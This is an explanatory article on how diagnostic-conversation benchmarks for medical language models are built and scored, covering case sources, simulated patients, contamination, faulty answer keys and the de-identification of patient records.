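# How medical language models are tested in diagnostic conversations, and what the tests show about safety

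## How a diagnostic conversation is turned into a test

A diagnostic-dialogue benchmark is a standard test in which a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, plays the doctor. The model interviews a simulated patient, names a diagnosis and often recommends care, and a scorer then grades what it did. Researchers build these tests because people already ask chatbots about their symptoms. *MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which one in six American adults consulted a chatbot for health information each month, and one in five British general practitioners used tools like ChatGPT in their practice.

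The older way to test a medical model is to give it exam questions, each of which sets out the whole case in a paragraph, including age, symptoms, examination findings and blood results. In a diagnostic dialogue, a clinician or model instead questions a patient to find the cause of a complaint, such as a headache, so what they learn depends on what they ask.

### Taking a history

Doctors call this questioning "taking a history". It opens with a question such as "what brings you in today?", and the patient describes the complaint in her own words. The doctor starts to form explanations almost at once. In the 1970s, researchers watched physicians and students think aloud as they interviewed patient actors. According to *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, the physicians settled early on one or a few hypotheses, then looked for facts to confirm or refute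 them. The students did the same, but the experts had better hypotheses. Success on one case did not predict success on the next.

The list of conditions that could explain a patient's findings, usually ranked, is the differential diagnosis. A useful question is one whose answer could reorder that list. Willis (2026), in *Information theory and diagnostic reasoning in primary care*, measures this with entropy, a quantity that expresses uncertainty in bits:

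$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of diagnosis $i$. Four equally likely diagnoses give an entropy of 2 bits. If a finding raises one of them to 70% and leaves the other three at 10% each, the entropy falls to 1.36 bits, so the finding provides 0.64 bits of information. A finding that is equally common in all four conditions provides none, even if it sounds alarming. The doctor has to choose a question before hearing the answer, so the value of a question is the average information gained over the answers the patient might give.

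Patients may not volunteer the facts that matter most for a diagnosis. In one of Willis's teaching cases, a woman has coughed for six months, and a chest X-ray, blood tests and trials of two treatments have not established the cause. When the doctor asks specifically whether the cough varies, she says that exercise and cold air make it worse, which points to asthma. She had not mentioned this earlier because she had not connected exercise or cold air with her cough.

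The doctor must still decide what to examine or test, and when to stop. No formula determines the stopping point. Willis describes the doctor narrowing the possibilities until one or more diagnoses are probable enough to guide reasonably safe action, so the decision depends on danger as well as probability. For example, a doctor can leave a probable cold unconfirmed but needs to ask another question if meningitis is possible, even if it is improbable.

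### What an exam question leaves out

The writer of an exam question has already picked out the facts that matter, put them into medical language and decided, by ending the paragraph, that the history is complete. The candidate only has to interpret it. This takes skill, but a large part of diagnosis happens earlier, while the doctor is taking the history. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), the study of Google's medical chatbot AMIE, cites a belief that in some settings doctors reach 60–80% of diagnoses through the history alone.

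Miller's pyramid, a 1990 scheme from medical education, ranks clinical competence in levels, from "knows" through "knows how" and "shows how" to performance in real practice. *MedQA-CS* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places multiple-choice questions on the two lowest levels. A correct answer to such a question shows that a model can recognise a disease from a finished description, but it does not show whether the model would have obtained that description itself.

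### The examination that the benchmarks copy

Medical schools had to work out how to test diagnostic conversations long before anyone tested a language model. *The objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) the true origins* reports that clinical exams before the 1970s tested physical examination but mostly left out history-taking, and that critics thought the marking was unreliable. The objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, was introduced to address these problems. Candidates move through a series of short stations, many of which have a patient actor, a person trained to play a patient from a script. Every candidate meets the same patient with the same story, and an examiner or the actor marks the candidate's performance on a checklist.

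*Early identification of struggling pre-clerkship learners using formative clinical skills OSCEs* describes an exam at one American medical school in which students spend 20 minutes with an actor, who then fills in a 30-item checklist on history, physical examination and communication. The staff chose 30 items because an actor could remember that many and complete the form in five minutes. Exams of this kind need many stations because a candidate's result on one case is a poor predictor of their result on the next. *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region* reports good reliability with more than ten stations. Licensing bodies in many countries have adopted the format. They often add an overall rating to the case-specific marks because a clinical conversation has no single correct course.

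A candidate scored by checklist can collect many marks, miss something essential and still pass the station. *Development of a dynamic clinical assessment for finals* raises this concern about using OSCEs for high-stakes decisions. Benchmarks that adopted the checklist have the same weakness.

Some researchers, including Tu and colleagues, have kept the actors, but interviews with actors are slow and expensive. MedRoundsQA has 1,387 cases, so testing each of the fifteen models it compares once on every case would take more than 20,000 interviews. Most benchmarks therefore use software to play the patient.

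### The four parts and what passes between them

An automated benchmark of this kind has four parts:

- The **case record** holds the structured facts of one case, including the reference diagnosis, which is the diagnosis that the benchmark counts as correct.
- The **simulated patient** is a language model or program that plays the patient from the case record.
- The **system under test** is the language model, with its prompts and tools, that plays the clinician.
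- The **scorer** compares what the system did with the case record. It may be a doctor, a fixed rule or an LLM judge, meaning a language model that grades another model's work.

MedRoundsQA gives the simulated patient and the system under test different information about each case. The case record has 24 slots for clinical facts, such as the site of a pain or a temperature, plus one for the diagnosis. The simulated patient receives the record without the diagnosis, so that it cannot give the answer away, and a persona that sets its manner, education, language and mood. The system under test receives only a brief chart note, with items such as examination findings, and has to ask for everything else. The two then talk for up to 20 turns, though the system may stop sooner, and at the end the system writes a one-line diagnosis. An LLM judge checks this line against the reference diagnosis, and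 further automatic measures use the transcript, for instance to count how many of the recorded facts the system obtained.

Any of the four parts can cause a low score. If the record omits a symptom, the interviewer can't discover it by asking. A simulated patient that denies a symptom it should have confirmed can mislead even a competent interviewer. If the simulated patient gives every fact in its first message, the test becomes like an exam question, because the interviewer no longer has to ask for the information.

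### One case, two interviews

In an invented test case, a 74-year-old woman has a headache caused by giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the artery walls that affects older people. The swollen arteries restrict blood flow, which can make chewing painful if it affects the jaw muscles and cause blindness if it affects the eyes. *P089 Jaw claudication without headache* (Khan and Khalid, 2026) gives the rate of irreversible visual impairment as 8–19% of patients.

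| Fact in the case record | What brings it out |
|---|---|
| A headache that will not go away | Nothing; she opens with it |
| Began three weeks ago at the right temple, moderate pain, never had one like it | Questions about the headache |
| Takes a tablet for blood pressure, sleeps badly | Questions about medicines and sleep |
| No fall, weakness or trouble speaking | Questions about these |
| Scalp sore when she brushes her hair | A question about her scalp |
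| Jaw aches when she chews, stops when she rests it | A question about her jaw or eating |
| Sight in the right eye went grey for a few minutes, twice last week | A question about her eyesight |
| Reference diagnosis: giant cell arteritis | Nothing; only the scorer has it |

Her silence about her jaw is realistic. Lim, Dures and colleagues (2023), in *Jaw claudication and jaw stiffness in giant cell arteritis*, analysed interviews with 36 patients, 20 of whom had had jaw symptoms. Some had attributed these symptoms to arthritis or old age.

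The first system asks when the headache began, where it is and whether she has had one like it before. She has not. A new headache at 74 could be a tension headache or a sign of bleeding inside the skull, a tumour or giant cell arteritis. The system asks about falls, weakness and speech, and her answers make bleeding less likely. It then asks about her scalp, jaw and eyesight. Red Whale's information sheet *Giant cell arteritis* (2022) lists questions about all three for patients over 50 who might have the disease. All three of her answers suggest giant cell arteritis, so the system stops asking questions, puts the disease first in its differential diagnosis and tells her to seek emergency assessment that day. This agrees with the *British Society for Rheumatology guideline on diagnosis and treatment* by Mackie, Dejaco and colleagues, which calls for immediate high-dose steroids when a clinician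 strongly suspects the disease, and for same-day assessment by an eye specialist for any patient with new visual loss, even if their sight has returned.

The second system asks when the headache began, where it is, how bad it is, whether she has had others, what medicines she takes and how she sleeps. It concludes that she has a tension headache from poor sleep, and suggests painkillers and a visit to her doctor if the pain lasts another two weeks. The questions are sensible and her answers are true, but the system has under-triaged her, which means it has advised less urgent care than her condition requires. She may lose her sight within those two weeks.

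Suppose the scorer uses a checklist with ten items: onset, site, severity, earlier headaches, medicines, sleep, falls or signs of stroke, scalp, jaw and eyesight. The first system scores seven and the second scores six. Scoring by the reference diagnosis separates them much more, since only the first system names it. But the second system might well have named it too if the scorer had given it the full record in one message, because a new headache with jaw pain and temporary loss of vision in an older person is close to the textbook description.

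The questions that the second system skipped were more informative than most of those it asked. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Symptoms, Physical Signs, and Laboratory Tests* (van der Geest, Sandovici and colleagues, 2020), a meta-analysis of 68 studies, gives each symptom a likelihood ratio, the factor by which its presence multiplies the odds of giant cell arteritis. The ratio is 1.33 for headache and 4.90 for jaw pain on chewing. If a doctor initially puts the probability of the disease at 10%, headache raises it to about 13% and jaw pain on chewing raises it to about 35%. The studies covered patients whom doctors already suspected of having the disease, so the ratios may differ in general practice.

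Brief loss of vision had a ratio of only 1.51, and the data could not rule out that it makes no difference to the odds. The question about eyesight still matters because, in a study of 339 patients that Mackie and colleagues cite, brief loss of vision and jaw pain on chewing each predicted permanent loss of sight. The answer barely changes the ranking of the diagnoses but greatly affects how fast she needs care, and a score based on diagnosis alone would not capture that urgency.

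In the harder cases, Mohamed and colleagues saw models end interviews without asking the one or two questions that human reviewers considered decisive. Asking the right question is not enough if nobody recognises that the answer matters, as happened in a case Khan and Khalid describe. A man of 82 with no headache told his doctor that his jaw hurt when he chewed. The doctor suspected cancer and referred him urgently, an optician's assessment attributed his failing sight to cataracts and existing retinal disease, and an emergency department sent him home. He woke the next morning blind in both eyes.

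### Whole interviews and single replies

MedRoundsQA runs the whole interview, so one omission can affect everything that follows. Other benchmarks fix the conversation in advance and grade only the next reply. OpenAI's HealthBench does this, as does the history-taking part of MedQA-CS, although its designers modelled it on an OSCE. In MedQA-CS, the model sees some opening information and the conversation so far, then produces one question. The scorer accepts the question if it matches a bank of reference questions and does not repeat an earlier one. *ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) uses 2,437 threads from a Reddit forum where physicians answer the public. It keeps the patients' follow-up questions as written and scores each turn.

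Next-reply tests give every model the same conversation, can use real patients' words, and avoid distortion from a simulated patient. But the model being tested did not choose the earlier questions. If the headache patient's conversation is cut just after she mentions her jaw, the test can show whether a model recognises the clue, but not whether it would have asked about it. If the conversation is cut earlier, a scorer can credit a good question about her jaw, but can't see how the model would have used the answer or whether it would have stopped asking questions two turns later.

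Some benchmarks fall between the two designs and release a case in stages. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) divides each case into 4, 8, 12 or 16 turns and records a model's accuracy when it first commits to a diagnosis and again after it has seen all the evidence. *ROUNDS* (2026) adds misleading opinions without new clinical evidence, and found that models sometimes gave up a correct diagnosis in response. Both can reveal whether a model commits too early or yields too easily. But both release evidence on a fixed schedule, so a model would learn about the headache patient's jaw pain even if it never asked.

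## Writing the cases and checking their quality

A benchmark for diagnostic conversations cannot be more reliable than its case records. Builders take cases from exam questions, published case reports, hospital records, clinicians who write them for the benchmark, or language models, and each source misrepresents patients in a different way.

### Where the cases come from

Exam questions are plentiful and come with an answer. Of the 1,387 cases in MedRoundsQA, 292 come from MedQA, a collection based on the American medical licensing exam, and 449 from MedMCQA, which draws on Indian medical entrance exams. The other 646 are diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Exam writers leave out details the candidate doesn't need, so records made from exam questions lack information a real patient could give. Mohamed and colleagues print the record of a 55-year-old smoker with emphysema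 in which 16 of 28 fields are empty, including his earlier illnesses, allergies and family history. They call the format a 24-slot record, but the published template has 28 fields besides the diagnosis. A system that sensibly asks this man about his family history learns nothing.

Case reports in journals describe real patients, usually with a diagnosis that later tests confirmed, and peer reviewers have read the account. For *LiveClin*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) worked with 239 physicians to turn 1,407 recent reports into 6,605 questions. But journals publish cases because they are unusual or instructive, so a benchmark built from case reports has too many rare diseases and strange presentations. Clinicians also write these reports with hindsight, so they mention the early symptoms that turned out to matter.

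Hospital records include the ordinary illnesses that journals leave out, but they contain only what a doctor asked about and thought worth typing. If nobody asked a patient with a headache about her jaw, her record will not mention it. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ClinDEF*, call real clinical cases the gold standard but generate their own, partly because records are noisy and contain gaps and ambiguities. Records also have to be de-identified before anyone can share them.

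Clinicians who write a case from scratch avoid the privacy problem and can decide every fact, including which symptoms the patient does not have. However, they start from the disease and tend to give the patient the features that doctors associate with it. They also choose which diseases appear. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 333 clinician-written cases with 304 different diagnoses, 278 of which occur only once. A common disease therefore usually counts no more than a rare one, so the average score does not measure how often a model would be right in a normal clinic.

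A language model can generate as many new cases as test developers want. It works from reference descriptions of diseases, so its patients are likely to match the textbook even more closely than those clinicians write.

### From an exam question to a case record

Mohamed and colleagues first used a language model to judge, yes or no, whether each question described a patient, asked for the diagnosis and gave enough information to reach one. Two general practitioners then independently reviewed the selected questions, and the team dropped any case on which the two doctors disagreed. These steps were meant to remove questions that were about treatment or isolated facts, or that depended on an image.

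The team then turned the prose of each question into a structured record. To choose a model for this, they compared the output of three models, slot by slot, with 100 questions that a general practitioner had converted by hand. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, came closest, so the team used it to convert the full set. It had to copy short phrases from the question where it could, and enter "NA" where the question gave no information.

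Three resident physicians (doctors in specialist training) divided the records among themselves and compared each one with the original question. They corrected wrong or misplaced entries, deleted facts the model had invented and added facts it had missed, but they could not add anything the question left unstated. Only one resident saw each case, and the published work gives no measure of how often two residents would have produced the same record. The residents were instructed to check that the diagnosis matched the answer in the source, so an exam answer that was wrong to begin with would pass this check.

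Each case also has a difficulty label. Four reasoning models answered every question six times, and the team recorded three things: the average number of reasoning steps $L_i$, the disagreement among the final answers $H_i$, and a confidence measure $C_i$, which combines how often an answer recurs with the confidence that the models report. They rescaled each to run from 0 to 1 and averaged them, with confidence reversed:

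$$d_i = \frac{\tilde{L}_i + \tilde{H}_i + (1 - \tilde{C}_i)}{3}$$

A question with the values 0.2, 0.1 and 0.9 scores 0.13, and one with 0.7, 0.8 and 0.3 scores 0.73. A clustering algorithm then divides the scores into easy, medium and hard. Physicians who had not seen these model-based labels rated 90 of the cases and agreed with the label on 80. They never rated an easy case as hard or a hard case as easy.

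However, both the models and the physicians read the full written question, so the label measures how hard a case is to interpret once all the facts are given. An interview can be difficult for other reasons. The headache case would probably be labeled easy, even though an interviewer may never learn about the patient's jaw or eyesight.

### From a disease to a case

The 35 clinicians who wrote KlinikeBench worked in the opposite direction. They came from Canada and China, and each began with a disease and built a patient around it. Fang and colleagues define a case, which they call a task, as

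$$t = (d, \Phi^+, \Phi^-, \pi, \mathcal{R}, M)$$

where $d$ is the disease, $\Phi^+$ the findings that the patient has, $\Phi^-$ the findings that she does not have and $\pi$ her persona. $\mathcal{R}$ lists the actions that the system must take, such as ordering a particular test, along with any constraints on them. $M$ lists the must-ask topics, which are the points of history that the clinicians say any competent interview has to raise. The median case has four must-ask topics and five required actions, but the range is wide: from none to 26 topics, and from one to 19 actions.

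A clinician first looks up a disease in PrimeKG, a database that links diseases to symptoms and other findings, and selects the findings for this patient. The clinician adds further details, then writes the patient's background, way of speaking and instructions on what to hold back. A language model helps polish and format the story.

The draft then goes through a live trial in which one model plays the doctor and another plays the patient. The clinician, who can see the reference diagnosis, watches the conversation and can advance it one turn at a time. The clinician marks individual turns as correct, partly correct or wrong, and looks especially for a patient who contradicts herself, a patient who reveals too much, and a requirement that no system could meet. The clinician then revises the draft and runs the trial again. Only cases the clinicians approved went into the benchmark.

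This trial catches faults that proofreading would miss. The residents who corrected the MedRoundsQA records compared one text with another, so they would not have noticed a record that was accurate but led the patient to reveal the decisive symptom in her first reply. The trial also risks tailoring a case to one particular model, if authors keep revising the case until that model can play it sensibly.

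Clinicians wrote only part of the information that a system can encounter in KlinikeBench. A language model wrote the results of 130 specialised investigations in advance. When a record has no vital signs, the software returns fixed values, and it fills some gaps in the history, medicines or allergies with default entries. Fang and colleagues confirmed that all 3,550 combinations of case and tool run without a software error, but they note that this does not show that every response is clinically accurate. For example, if a patient has an infection and the case's author forgot to enter her fever, the fixed temperature could mislead the system.

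### The record for the headache case

In this style, the record for the headache patient might look as follows.

| Part of the record | Entry | When the system learns it |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex and complaint | Woman of 74 with a headache that will not go away | At once |
| The headache | Right temple, three weeks, moderate, unlike any before | On asking |
| Medicines and sleep | A tablet for blood pressure; sleeps badly | On asking |
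| Scalp, jaw and eyes | Sore scalp; jaw aches on chewing; sight in the right eye went grey twice last week | On asking about each |
| Findings she does not have | No fall, weakness or trouble speaking | On asking; she answers no |
| Blood test for inflammation | Raised | On ordering the test |
| Persona | Brief answers; puts her jaw ache down to age | Hidden, but it shapes her replies |
| Reference diagnosis | Giant cell arteritis | Hidden |
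| Accepted alternative | Temporal arteritis | Hidden |
| Must-ask topics | Scalp, jaw, eyesight | Hidden |
| Required actions | Blood test, urgent steroids, same-day eye assessment | Hidden |

What a case tests depends on which facts the system gets at once and which it gets only by asking. In MedRoundsQA, the chart note for the man with emphysema includes an X-ray showing overinflated lungs and a flattened diaphragm, so the system has strong evidence for the diagnosis before it asks anything. The headache patient's chart note would also give strong evidence if it mentioned a tender, swollen artery at the temple.

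The format of the record can also cause errors. MedRoundsQA has one field for the names of all the symptoms and one for their timing. The timing field would have to hold both the headache patient's three weeks of pain and last week's loss of sight, and a careless conversion could merge the two.

### Safeguards

Duplicates are the simplest fault to check for. A case that appears twice counts twice, and if one copy is in a training set and the other in a test set, the test no longer measures how a model handles a new case. Even well-known collections contain duplicates. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) found ten pairs with identical question text in MedBullets, one of the four sets of medical questions it used to test models. A search for identical text will not find two versions of the same patient with a different age or manner. Doctorina MedBench, a benchmark from a company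 that sells a medical chatbot, therefore gives all variants of a case a common parent number and counts them as one case.

Negative findings need an explicit entry because an empty field may mean either that the patient does not have the symptom or that nobody recorded it. Fang and colleagues had clinicians enter the absent findings themselves, and did not treat a symptom as absent just because PrimeKG had no link between it and the disease. Mohamed and colleagues handle missing symptoms inconsistently. When they chose a model to play the patient, they counted "No" as the correct reply to a question about a symptom missing from the record, but they instruct the patient model to say "I am not sure about that". Answering "No" can rule out a disease only because an exam writer had no reason to mention the symptom, while answering "I am not sure about that" gives no useful information in response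 to a good question.

A list of accepted alternative diagnoses prevents a system from losing marks for giving the correct diagnosis under a different name. For example, a scorer who insists on the exact words "giant cell arteritis" would reject "temporal arteritis", an older term for the same disease. The list also has to cover cases in which the facts support two diagnoses equally well. Deciding whether they do takes clinical judgement and is a common source of dispute.

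The cases should not change once testing starts. Builders can guarantee this by freezing a version, which means recording the date and publishing a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters a single character. Without a hash, an outsider cannot tell whether the builders adjusted a reference diagnosis after seeing their favoured system's answers.

The last safeguard is review by doctors who did not write the cases and have no stake in the result. Case writers know what they meant, so they miss ambiguities that would confuse another reader. Reviewers who have seen the reference diagnosis can also miss problems, because almost any case looks reasonable once they know the answer. A stricter check is to give an outside doctor the record without the diagnosis and ask them to make their own.

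### What went wrong in Doctorina MedBench

In *Doctorina MedBench*, Kozlova, Salavei and colleagues (2026) describe most of these safeguards and, unusually, list the ones they cannot document. All the researchers work for the company that makes the Doctorina chatbot, which the benchmark compares with OpenAI's GPT-5 on 254 cases that physicians invented.

The study team says it froze the cases before the comparison and did not use any model's output to change a reference label afterwards. But the surviving files contain no freeze date, version number or hash, so nobody can verify this. The exact prompts for the simulated patient and the scorer are also gone, as are the full results for each case. At least two physicians reviewed every case before the team included it, but they belonged to the team and the review was not blinded. The team kept only the labels on which the reviewers finally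 agreed, so nobody can tell how often they disagreed at first.

The comparison was uneven because Doctorina had a structured workflow for taking a history, while GPT-5 received a two-sentence prompt: "Imagine that you are a doctor. Make a diagnosis or diagnoses." The prompt included no instruction to ask questions, and GPT-5 rarely asked any. It averaged 0.66 exchanges per case, against 11.85 for Doctorina, and had only 167 exchanges in total, so at least 87 cases had none. Kozlova and colleagues accept that the result does not show that Doctorina is better than GPT-5 with equivalent instructions.

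Even so, GPT-5 named a correct diagnosis in 86.6% of cases, compared with 91.3% for Doctorina. The scoring was lenient, because a system passed if any of its final diagnoses was correct, but a model that asks almost no questions should still not do this well on a test of history-taking. The most likely explanation is that the opening messages already contain most of the information a system needs. Before releasing a test, its builders could give a model only the opening messages, then drop or rewrite the cases it solves.

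The team ran 261 cases but kept only 254, because Doctorina did not finish six and GPT-5 did not finish one. They reason, fairly, that a careful system may decline to give a diagnosis when it lacks information. If every unfinished case counted as a failure, Doctorina's lead of 4.7 percentage points could fall to 2.3, depending on how each system did on the cases that the other left unfinished.

### Contamination

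A benchmark is contaminated when its test cases appear in a model's training data. Exam questions are especially at risk because those in MedQA and MedMCQA have been online with their answers for years. Converting a question into an interview removes the original wording but keeps the combination of age, symptoms and diagnosis, which a model might still recognise.

Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for contamination by showing models only the answer options and asking them to write the question. The two best models reconstructed about a quarter of the questions. All twelve models in this part of the study scored higher on the questions they could reconstruct, by an average of 7.4 percentage points when answering with the options and 14.5 without them.

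Follow-up checks found little sign that models recite the exams word for word, though they could still have absorbed the gist of a case without its wording. Two independent runs of another model, Claude Opus 5.5, inspected 120 successful reconstructions, and neither found one that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original. For 107 of them, both runs concluded that a reader could have inferred the question from the options and ordinary medical knowledge. In a further test, models had to complete a question from its first half, with or without the name of its dataset. The completions overlapped with the true text almost equally in the two conditions, scoring 22.4 and 22.3 out of 100. The higher scores on reconstructed questions also disappeared when the analysis compared models on the same question, which suggests that these questions are easier.

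Another approach is to compare a model's performance on cases from before and after its training cutoff, the date at which its training data end. Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026) did this for 38 models in *LiveMedBench* and found that 84% did worse on the later cases, which they present as evidence of contamination. But the drop could also reflect missing knowledge, since a model's training data can't include guidelines published after the cutoff. When they let models look up medical literature, much of the lost performance came back. That fits missing knowledge better than memorization of the earlier cases, though both probably contributed to the drop.

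### Wrong answer keys

An answer key can be wrong when published or become wrong as medicine changes. Nananukul and Kejriwal had Claude Opus 5.5 audit 612 questions from their four question sets, which include MedQA and MedMCQA. They chose 552 of these because they looked suspicious. The four leading models disagreed on 445, and all twelve models got the other 107 wrong. The remaining 60 were questions that all twelve got right. They instructed a second AI reviewer to defend the published key, and upheld a complaint only if that reviewer also rejected the key.

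Of the 612 questions, 125 failed the audit. The answer key was wrong in 22 and outdated in three. Another 37 had an alternative answer that was just as defensible, and 63 were ambiguous or flawed. Errors were concentrated among the 107 questions that every model appeared to get wrong, of which 65 failed. None of the 60 questions that every model had solved failed. The sample contains many hard questions, so these figures do not give an error rate for the exams as a whole. The auditor is also a model and may share the mistakes of the models whose answers it supports, so Nananukul and Kejriwal have released the disputed questions for clinicians to check. Removing all 125 questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and barely changed the ranking.

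Human reviewers have found similar faults. For *Medmarks* (2026), a practising physician read samples from several question sets and found items in MedQA that nobody could answer as written, including one that refers to a missing summary. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) used 319 MedQA questions, most of them chosen because GPT-4's answers had not matched the key. Some clinicians who assessed the model's answers without seeing the key disagreed with the key, and it was not always clear whether the clinicians or the key was wrong. The clinicians had trained in Britain and the questions assume American practice, so an answer in the key can be right in one country but wrong in the other.

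Builders can also introduce errors. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) audits a test of medical calculations whose builders had used GPT-4 to extract values from patient notes. In one case the model had apparently entered haemoglobin, a protein in red blood cells, as albumin, a different blood protein, which gave a physiologically impossible value. In another, faulty code counted part of a coma score twice. Physicians reviewed seven of the flagged errors and agreed that all seven were errors. MedRoundsQA relies on the same kind of extraction, so the residents' corrections are especially important.

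Dialogue benchmarks built from multiple-choice exams have a further problem because they remove the answer options. In the exam, the keyed answer only has to be the best of the options offered. Without them, it has to be the best of all possible diagnoses, and some keyed answers were never meant to meet that standard. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Much of this fall must come from models relying on the options, but some may come from questions with more than one reasonable answer.

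### Fresh cases and generated cases

One remedy for contamination is to keep replacing the cases. LiveMedBench collects new cases every week from four online medical communities, in English and Chinese, where verified physicians reply to questions. It had 2,756 cases at publication. One language model separates each discussion into the patient's facts, the question and the doctor's advice. A second model checks that more than half of the information needed to answer is present, and compares the advice with guidelines and research papers. If the evidence contradicts any part of the advice, the case is discarded. A third model discards any case that contains a fact missing from the original discussion.

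Recent cases stop being new as later models are trained. LiveMedBench accepts posts from January 2023 onwards, so many of its cases predate the training cutoffs of current models, and only those posted after a model's cutoff are new to it. The reference answers are also weaker than those in an exam or a case report, because they come from doctors who may never have examined the patient. LiveMedBench rejects every case in which the doctor's advice conflicts with the literature, which removes some of the disagreements that make medicine difficult. It also presents each case in a single message, so the cases would have to be turned into records before a dialogue benchmark could use them.

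ClinDEF generates each case by picking a disease from a database of diseases and symptoms, retrieving an encyclopedia passage about it, and having a language model write a matching patient profile with a history, symptoms, examination findings and test results. Five clinicians checked 200 of the resulting cases and their conversations. By majority vote, they judged that 99% did not reveal the diagnosis early and 93.5% were realistic and medically consistent.

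A model cannot have memorised ClinDEF's patients, because they are created when the test begins. But it may well have read the encyclopedia article used to write the case, so success shows that it can recognise a typical description of the disease. The cases are also less fixed than a written record. Tang and colleagues instruct the simulated patient to improvise when the case does not contain an answer, and the program that supplies test results invents plausible ones from the description of the disease. Two systems that ask the same question about the same patient could therefore get different answers.

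Changing the cases makes scores harder to compare. Tang and colleagues therefore generated five sets of 300 cases and ran every model on all five. The standard errors of the average accuracies ranged from about one to three percentage points, and the top seven models were only about five points apart. A gap of a point or two between models tested on different sets may therefore come only from differences between the generated cases.

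## Keeping patient information out of the data

Benchmarks that draw on hospital records or online forums use the histories of real people, who could be harmed if an employer, an insurer or a neighbour recognised them. Before sharing such text, its owner has to de-identify it, which means removing or replacing details that could show who a patient is. Software now finds most names and phone numbers, but it has more trouble with ordinary facts that identify a person only when they occur together.

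### Why names are the easy part

Suppose a patient in a town of 20,000 has a disease that affects one person in 10,000. About two people in the town have it. If the patient also mentions driving a school bus, anyone who knows the town can probably work out who is speaking. The patient may still be identifiable after the town's name is removed. In a state of five million, about 500 people have the disease, and if one person in 500 drives a school bus, the disease and the job together still narrow the search to roughly one person.

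Facts of this kind are called quasi-identifiers. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of Washington State hospital discharge data, which included the hospital, diagnosis and doctor but no patient names or addresses. News reports about 81 named patients were enough to match 35 of them to one record each.

Consultations contain more of these facts than a database does, because patients mention details of their lives when they explain their symptoms. The headache patient might say that her jaw first hurt at her granddaughter's wedding, or that she has had to stop playing the organ at church. Her doctor might ask about work, travel and illness in the family. A program that only searches for capital letters and digits would miss these details.

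### What the law requires

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, covers healthcare providers, insurers and the firms that handle data for them. According to guidance from HHS, the US health department, these organisations can de-identify data in either of two ways.

The first route, Safe Harbor, requires removing 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, email addresses, record numbers and full-face photographs. The list also covers places smaller than a state, except for the first three digits of a postcode if the area sharing those digits has more than 20,000 people. Dates can keep only the year, and ages over 89 become "90 or older". The last item covers any other unique number, characteristic or code.

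The organisation must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. HHS gives the example of a patient whose record lists the occupation "former president of the State University". Removing the other identifiers would not be enough, because the occupation combined with almost any other detail would identify the patient.

The second route is expert determination. A person with suitable statistical training must find and document that the risk of identification is very small. The expert must consider what the expected recipient could learn by combining the data with other reasonably available information. This route can preserve details that Safe Harbor would remove, such as exact dates, if the expert can justify keeping them.

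HHS accepts that either route leaves some risk, which it calls very small but "not zero". Once data meet the standard, HIPAA no longer restricts their use. HHS also states that being aware of studies on re-identification does not by itself give an organisation actual knowledge. A hospital could therefore release notes under Safe Harbor even if its staff had read that language models can match such text to people. *Paradox of De-identification* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the rule was designed for tables of categories, not for clinical narrative. In the example above, Safe Harbor would remove the town but normally leave the state, the disease and the job.

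The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has no list of identifiers to remove. Data are anonymous only if nobody could identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology. If a hospital replaces names with codes and keeps the key, the data are still personal data for that hospital. Because this standard depends on the available technology, text that was once anonymous can stop being anonymous as matching tools improve.

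### Finding the identifiers

The first practical step is to detect patient information. The oldest programs use dictionaries and patterns, such as the format of a phone number. Later ones use neural networks trained on annotated notes, but these can fail on notes from other sources. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a network trained on one collection that found only 39% of the names in another, compared with 97% for dictionary tools. A general language model needs written instructions but no training on annotated notes.

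Palacios and colleagues compared the three approaches on 100 notes from a children's cancer service in Houston, in which annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers. They measured each system's recall (the share of marked identifiers it removed) and precision (the share of its removals that annotators had marked).

| System | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns alone | 57.4% | 96.4% |
| OpenMed PII, a trained network | 80.1% | 69.4% |
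| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.0% | 88.3% |

DeepSeek V3.2 had the highest recall, 98.3%, but it also removed 2,264 pieces of text that the annotators had not marked. Stanford's TiDE, which combines patterns with a trained network, had a recall of 75.9%. TiDE normally receives a list of each patient's real identifiers, which it did not have in this test, so the figure understates its usual performance.

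Dates made up 72% of the marked identifiers, so these averages mostly reflect how well a system finds dates. Even the best language models found only 50–78% of unusual codes such as pager numbers. They also missed local terms such as "TCH", for Texas Children's Hospital, because the instructions listed only the standard legal categories. When the researchers added descriptions of these other kinds of identifier to the instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's misses of this type fell from 61 to 13.

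The human annotation also had gaps. The models removed 414 apparent identifiers that the annotators had overlooked. An expert reviewed 49 of these, taken from the ten notes with the most disagreement, and confirmed them all. Marking the same terms wherever they occurred in those ten notes added 227 identifiers, so the original annotation had missed at least 13% of the identifiers in them. Other notes probably had fewer gaps, but measuring recall against a flawed annotation can still overstate or understate it.

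Software that detects identifying information is particularly weak at finding professions. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026) reports that its detector found every patient name in a set of hospital notes but only 72.7% of the text naming professions. It found 21.4% of the text naming organisations outside healthcare, though there were only seven examples. Two other detectors, one from OpenAI, found no professions.

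Even a recall of 99% leaves many identifiers in a large collection. If 10,000 dialogues contain four identifiers each, the number that remain is

$$10{,}000 \times 4 \times (1 - 0.99) = 400$$

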